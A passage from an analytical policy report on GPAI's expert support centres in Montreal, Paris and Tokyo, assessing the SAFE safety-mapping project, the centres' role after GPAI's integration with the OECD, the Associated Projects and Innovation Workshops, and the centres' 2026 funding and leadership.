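The report's sourcing is uneven. Two footnotes, for estimates of catastrophic risk by Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, contain links tagged as coming from ChatGPT. The tags show how somebody found the links, but they don't show that a chatbot wrote the report. More seriously, both links lead to news sites when the report could have cited the original remarks. The introduction also says that most AI researchers in a survey saw a risk of human extinction, but the footnote says the question covered extinction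 "or other extremely bad AI-related outcomes". The report also lacks the database's address and has only a note to insert it.

### Did SAFE do what it planned?

SAFE made a reasonable start on its first step. The map covers the main types of risk, and the comparison of safety institutes is a useful introduction to what each one does. But the plan was to map all initiatives and companies, and Hodes and Corruble accept that their version is not exhaustive.

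SAFE fell furthest short on the second step. Hodes and Corruble write that the map "primarily catalogs available solutions" and does not evaluate them comprehensively. Elsewhere they say it includes assessments of effectiveness where evidence exists, but they give no examples. A company choosing between two safeguards would need to know how often each one fails, what it costs and whether it works on the company's own model. SAFE did better on coordination, because it brought together institutions that might not otherwise have collaborated.

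Whether SAFE completed the third step depends on what "deploy" means. The project presented its results to GPAI's members and published them, which is all NICT's description requires. But deploying a safety measure ordinarily means putting it into practice, and the project's documents don't mention any government or company that did so because of SAFE.

It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the database. The article on the OECD's website said the database would be updated continuously and expressed hope that the map would be added to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Hodes and Corruble, however, said updates would depend on funding. NICT's project page still links to the database but gives no date for its latest revision. Safety methods change quickly, so a list from early 2025 would by now leave out a great deal.

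### What Tokyo has led since

The Tokyo centre organised GPAI's Innovation Workshop in May 2025, its first project under the new arrangements with the OECD. It has also worked on agentic AI, student research and AI for different languages and cultures.

In February 2025 NICT said that Tokyo was "set to lead" a project on agentic AI that year. By November it was a proposed GPAI project for 2026, which the OECD's secretariat presented and planned to carry out jointly (NICT, 2025). Tokyo's part has included case studies based on interviews with companies and other organisations in several countries, which Harayama reported on to GPAI's members in June 2026 (NICT, 2026). The case studies are more modest than SAFE's call for companies to stop developing agentic AI, but they should produce better evidence of how organisations deal with it.

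The Student Communities project is older than the Tokyo centre, as it continues the student research on AI at work that Paris supported. The Ema Laboratory at the University of Tokyo ran the project's secretariat until NICT took over in 2025. The centre has since helped the project spread. A similar community started in India after a small workshop there in February 2026, according to NICT's *2025年度 学生コミュニティプロジェクト活動報告会 実施報告*, a report on the project's meeting that March.

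The work on languages comes closest to NICT's original case for hosting a centre. NICT has long experience with speech translation, and one of its researchers presented that work at an OECD workshop for Southeast Asian officials in March 2026 (NICT, 2026). Most large language models work best in languages with plenty of written data, so a translation laboratory can offer practical help to countries whose languages have less. The plans for 2026 included a GPAI project on multilingual and multicultural AI, which would be a better test than SAFE of whether NICT's own research can strengthen GPAI's work.

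## What can the centres do since GPAI joined the OECD?

Since July 2024 the centres have been able to propose projects to GPAI's governments and to run their own under a separate label. They take no part in the governments' decisions and receive no money from GPAI's budget. This leaves them fairly free to choose their work but also makes that work easy for governments to ignore.

### Why GPAI changed

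GPAI's secretariat worked at the OECD under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that ran until December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year and failed. They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024, and a group that began with 18 members met to work out GPAI's future. GPAI's concept note on the change gives no reason for the failure of the talks (GPAI, 2024).

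The group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name. On 7 March 2024 the Executive Council, where member governments met at working level, chose the second. This also solved the immediate problem, because the OECD's financial rules would apply and members no longer needed a separate agreement to pay for the secretariat.

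The centres' position took longer to settle. The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the text clarify the centres' role. The concept note doesn't identify who wanted this condition, though Canada, France and Japan had an obvious interest in it because they pay for the centres. The Council approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to comment, and not replying counted as approval.

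GPAI and the OECD announced their integrated partnership in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024, the same week the Tokyo centre opened. In the declaration issued there (GPAI, 2024), ministers promised closer cooperation between governments and experts, including through the "active role" of the centres.

### The centres' formal rights

The partnership has three governing bodies. The Council, a meeting of ministers, gives general direction. The Plenary, which meets at least twice a year, approves the programme of work and the publications and admits new members, all by consensus. A Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but takes no decisions.

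Under the concept note, each centre has the following place in this structure:

- It is an observer in the Plenary, so it can join the discussion but cannot approve or block anything.
- It has a seat on the Steering Group and can put items on the agenda, including projects.
- It can propose practical projects to the Plenary and lead initiatives such as the Innovation Workshops.
- Its own country continues to fund it, and it can accept money or help in kind for particular projects.

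Like the centres, business, civil society and trade unions observe the Plenary and take part in the Steering Group, so the centres have about as much formal influence as an interest group. The centres' advantage is that they have staff and can carry out what they propose.

The secretariat's role changed more than the centres' did. It used to stay out of the experts' technical work, which the centres supported. The merger combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's own network, and the secretariat now coordinates them all and organises GPAI-branded events. For a policy report, it drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary, writes the full text and submits it for approval. A centre can contribute at several of these stages, but a report can be completed without any centre's involvement.

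### Two routes for an output

A centre that wants to publish something can seek the Plenary's approval or use a separate label, now "GPAI Associated Project".

| | GPAI output | GPAI Associated Project |
|---|---|---|
| **Members' role** | The Plenary reviews and approves the result by consensus | Members receive notice of the proposal and have three weeks to comment |
| **Branding** | GPAI and OECD logos | A distinct label that shows a link to GPAI |
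| **Money from the partnership** | Possible | None |

The concept note called the second label an "affiliated brand" and left its name and logo for later. By 2025 the name "GPAI-associated project" was in use, and that year's work plan gave the label to the Tokyo Innovation Workshop, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. The label has the purpose the note set out, but it is unclear who chose the name. The OECD's current description of the projects doesn't mention the three-week rule, so members may have changed it since the note.

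Before the merger, governments approved a project's plan but not its results. The Plenary now approves the results of GPAI's main work, but the rules for an Associated Project don't require approval of either its plan or its results. A member can criticise a proposal, but the concept note doesn't specify what happens if the centre disagrees. The Associated Project label is therefore not evidence that governments support a project's conclusions or have checked its quality.

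Associated Projects let experts try ideas that not every government would accept. The experts' 2023 proposal on detecting AI-generated content, for example, would now need the consent of every member to carry the GPAI logo, including members whose companies it would restrict. The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* presents this division as a strength, since GPAI projects build consensus on policy while Associated Projects explore how to put ideas into practice.

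### How a workshop idea became a project

Most new ideas for Associated Projects are supposed to come from the yearly Innovation Workshop. Montreal hosted the first in 2023 and Paris the second in 2024. The third, in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025, drew over 170 participants from 41 countries. Government officials were the largest group at 44%, and 41% of participants came from Asia. Japan's communications ministry and its development agency supported the workshop, and seven companies, including Fujitsu, Microsoft and the Japanese arm of Amazon Web Services, sponsored it, according to NICT's *Tokyo Innovation Workshop*.

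The participants split into 12 groups under four themes. Those working on AI in the Global South (mainly the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) were concerned that richer countries had developed most of the technology and that the gap in its use was growing. They proposed "AI Living Labs for Impact". A living lab is usually a real setting, such as a hospital or a town, where researchers try out a technology with the people who will use it. The proposed labs would collect and share good practices, and anyone interested could take part and learn from them.

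Two weeks later the Tokyo centre reported the workshop's results to the Plenary in Paris. NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) mentions praise for the workshop, but no decision on any of its proposals. The centres did not need a decision from the Plenary under the rules for Associated Projects.

"Living labs for impact" is now one of nine Associated Projects under the 2026 work plan. The OECD describes it as an online platform, open to everyone, for collecting, testing and sharing good practices in areas such as health, education and energy. It will hold examples of AI use, technical solutions, training and governance frameworks. The project still aims to help developing economies cooperate, but it now sounds more like a collection of resources than a set of laboratories. It also resembles the AI Living Lab, which GPAI's experts began in 2022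 to publish cases from workplaces. It is unclear whether the new platform will build on that work.

A second workshop proposal became a project. The group on languages and cultures wanted a "Multicultural AI Consortium" that would build datasets for neglected languages, starting from a UN list of endangered ones, and develop ways to measure whether AI systems are culturally safe. The 2026 project, "Multilingual and multicultural AI", keeps the datasets and adds AI models. The OECD's summary mentions neither the consortium nor the measurements.

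Three other proposals are not on the published list:

- **A map of governance frameworks.** It would compare the detailed requirements of documents such as the OECD's principles and the US government's framework for managing AI risk, so that a company could see where they agree or conflict.
- **Shared rules for data.** Voluntary technical standards and contract terms would make it easier to share data across borders, and countries would test them together.
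- **Open-source tools.** Researchers would look for gaps in the existing tools for governing AI, classify the tools by the stage of development at which they help, and make them easier to use.

The OECD names only seven of the nine projects, so one of these could be among the two it doesn't name. This is unlikely, because the OECD also says the centres are launching two new projects that build on the Tokyo workshop, and it names both.

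### The rest of the 2026 programme

Two of the projects deal with access to data. VIADUCT (Virtuous Innovative Approaches and Data Use Collaboration for AI Training) brings together organisations that hold data and developers who want to train AI on it. A publisher, for example, might be willing to share its archive but worry about payment, copyright and how the developer will later use the text. VIADUCT's researchers combine technology, economics and law to find arrangements that both sides would accept, and plan to base their reports on specific cases. The project overlaps with the Tokyo proposal on shared rules for data, though the OECD does not connect the two.

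The Government Data Sharing Roadmap offers public bodies tools for sharing the data they hold while protecting privacy and making sure that different systems can use it. The plan for 2026 was to hold workshops for GPAI's members, which gives this project a more direct link to governments than most of the others have.

The AI@Work Labs Network connects laboratories that study how AI changes jobs. It published a survey of the field in its 2025 report and planned to add laboratories and begin joint research in 2026. The French labour ministry's five-year commitment to LaborIA, one of the network's members, has ended, and it is unclear whether the ministry renewed it.

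"Scaling responsible AI solutions" pairs teams building AI systems with expert mentors, and in 2025 it invited applications for its third international group. The student project is the only one in which the OECD gives each centre a separate activity. CEIMIA runs an exercise called SimuvAction, Inria runs an AI Grand Challenge, and NICT runs field research by students.

The student project has also spread furthest beyond the three host countries. At the February 2026 workshop in India, 62 students from 20 universities worked in five groups and tested their findings against the views of invited experts. The *Mini-Innovation Workshop Report* (2026) from CEMCA, a Commonwealth education agency for Asia, lists poor understanding of AI and weak representation of some languages and cultures among the problems the students identified.

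Ideas for later projects should come from the fourth Innovation Workshop, held in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026 at the invitation of the country's science ministry. It was much smaller than the Tokyo workshop, with 75 participants from over fifteen countries. It covered AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), a press release from the lead organiser, names no proposals from the workshop.

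The same press release says the workshop's subjects reflect Canadian priorities, which is predictable. GPAI's members can comment on what a centre does, but national funding gives the centre a strong reason to choose work that its own government values.

### What integration gained, and what it risks

The first argument for integration is that GPAI and the OECD were duplicating work. In early 2024 GPAI had working groups on data governance and responsible AI, and the OECD had similar ones on AI data and privacy and on AI risk and accountability. Many of the same governments paid for both organisations and sent officials to both sets of meetings.

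The merger also expanded GPAI from 29 members in June 2024 to 44 when the integrated partnership began, according to the OECD (2024). Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since. A centre can now present its ideas to more governments and seek help from more experts.

Fees fell too, though the saving is smaller than it appears and none of it goes to the centres. Each member used to contribute €54,000 a year to the secretariat. Countries outside the OECD now pay €20,000, and OECD countries pay through their contributions to the OECD's core budget. The old system raised almost €1.6 million a year if all 29 members paid in full. The six countries outside the OECD at the start of the partnership would together pay €120,000. The OECD's budget has to cover most of the difference, unless combining the two secretariats saved that much.

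The main risk is that the centres' projects have little to do with what governments decide. When GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, ministers named their priorities for its future work. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) lists six key projects, including better tracking of national AI policies, new data on computing capacity and investment, a toolkit for policymakers and a study of AI in agriculture. None of the seven Associated Projects that the OECD names is on the list. The centres appear in a separate paragraph, where ministers welcomed an update on their pilots, challenges and work with young people.

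A two-page diplomatic summary is limited evidence. In one important exception, ministers also asked for more analysis of agentic AI, the subject of the Tokyo centre's joint project with the secretariat. This suggests that the centres may reach governments more effectively by working on GPAI's main programme than by running Associated Projects.

Duplication could also return inside the partnership. The OECD already has an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and ministers want it to include more open-source tools. The living labs platform will collect technical solutions and governance frameworks as well. A small public agency looking for help would probably prefer one good collection to two partial ones, so the centres should explain how theirs will differ or add their material to the OECD's.

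### Funding and leadership in 2026

Canada's first federal commitment to the Montreal centre, of up to C$10 million, has run out, and it is unclear what replaced it. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists an agreement to pay C$8.818 million to Montréal International, the agency that led the centre's creation. The agreement began on 9 July 2020 and covered the operating costs of setting up a new international AI organisation in Montreal. The entry doesn't name CEIMIA, but its purpose, date and recipient are consistent with the centre's creation.

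The agreement was due to end on 31 March 2025, but that month the Government of Canada extended it to 30 September. It added no money, so the centre had six more months to spend the original sum.

The OECD still describes all three centres as nationally funded, so CEIMIA may have a new federal agreement, but it doesn't mention one in its own statements. In May 2026 it said it intended to align its work with Canada's coming AI strategy. When the government published the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June, CEIMIA (2026) welcomed it and offered to help carry it out, but announced no grant.

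CEIMIA has continued to find work outside GPAI. In July 2025 it organised a workshop with the Canadian government on using the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, as part of Canada's G7 presidency. *CEIMIA in Action* (Séguin, 2025) also reports a September webinar supported by Google.org, Google's charitable arm. On 18 November 2026, the Montreal research consortium IVADO published 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly, written with CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada (IVADO, 2026). CEIMIA has therefore survived the end of the agreement, but these activities don't show how secure its finances are.

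The Paris and Tokyo centres still appear to have no published budgets of their own, but they are part of large public institutes, so losing a single grant should affect them less.

The centres' leadership does not appear to have changed recently. Sophie Fallaha was still CEIMIA's executive director in June 2026. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* lists Yuko Harayama as secretary general in Tokyo and Aurélie Simard as executive director in Paris, but the page is undated. Its title is a joint name the three centres have adopted, and it does not mention GPAI.
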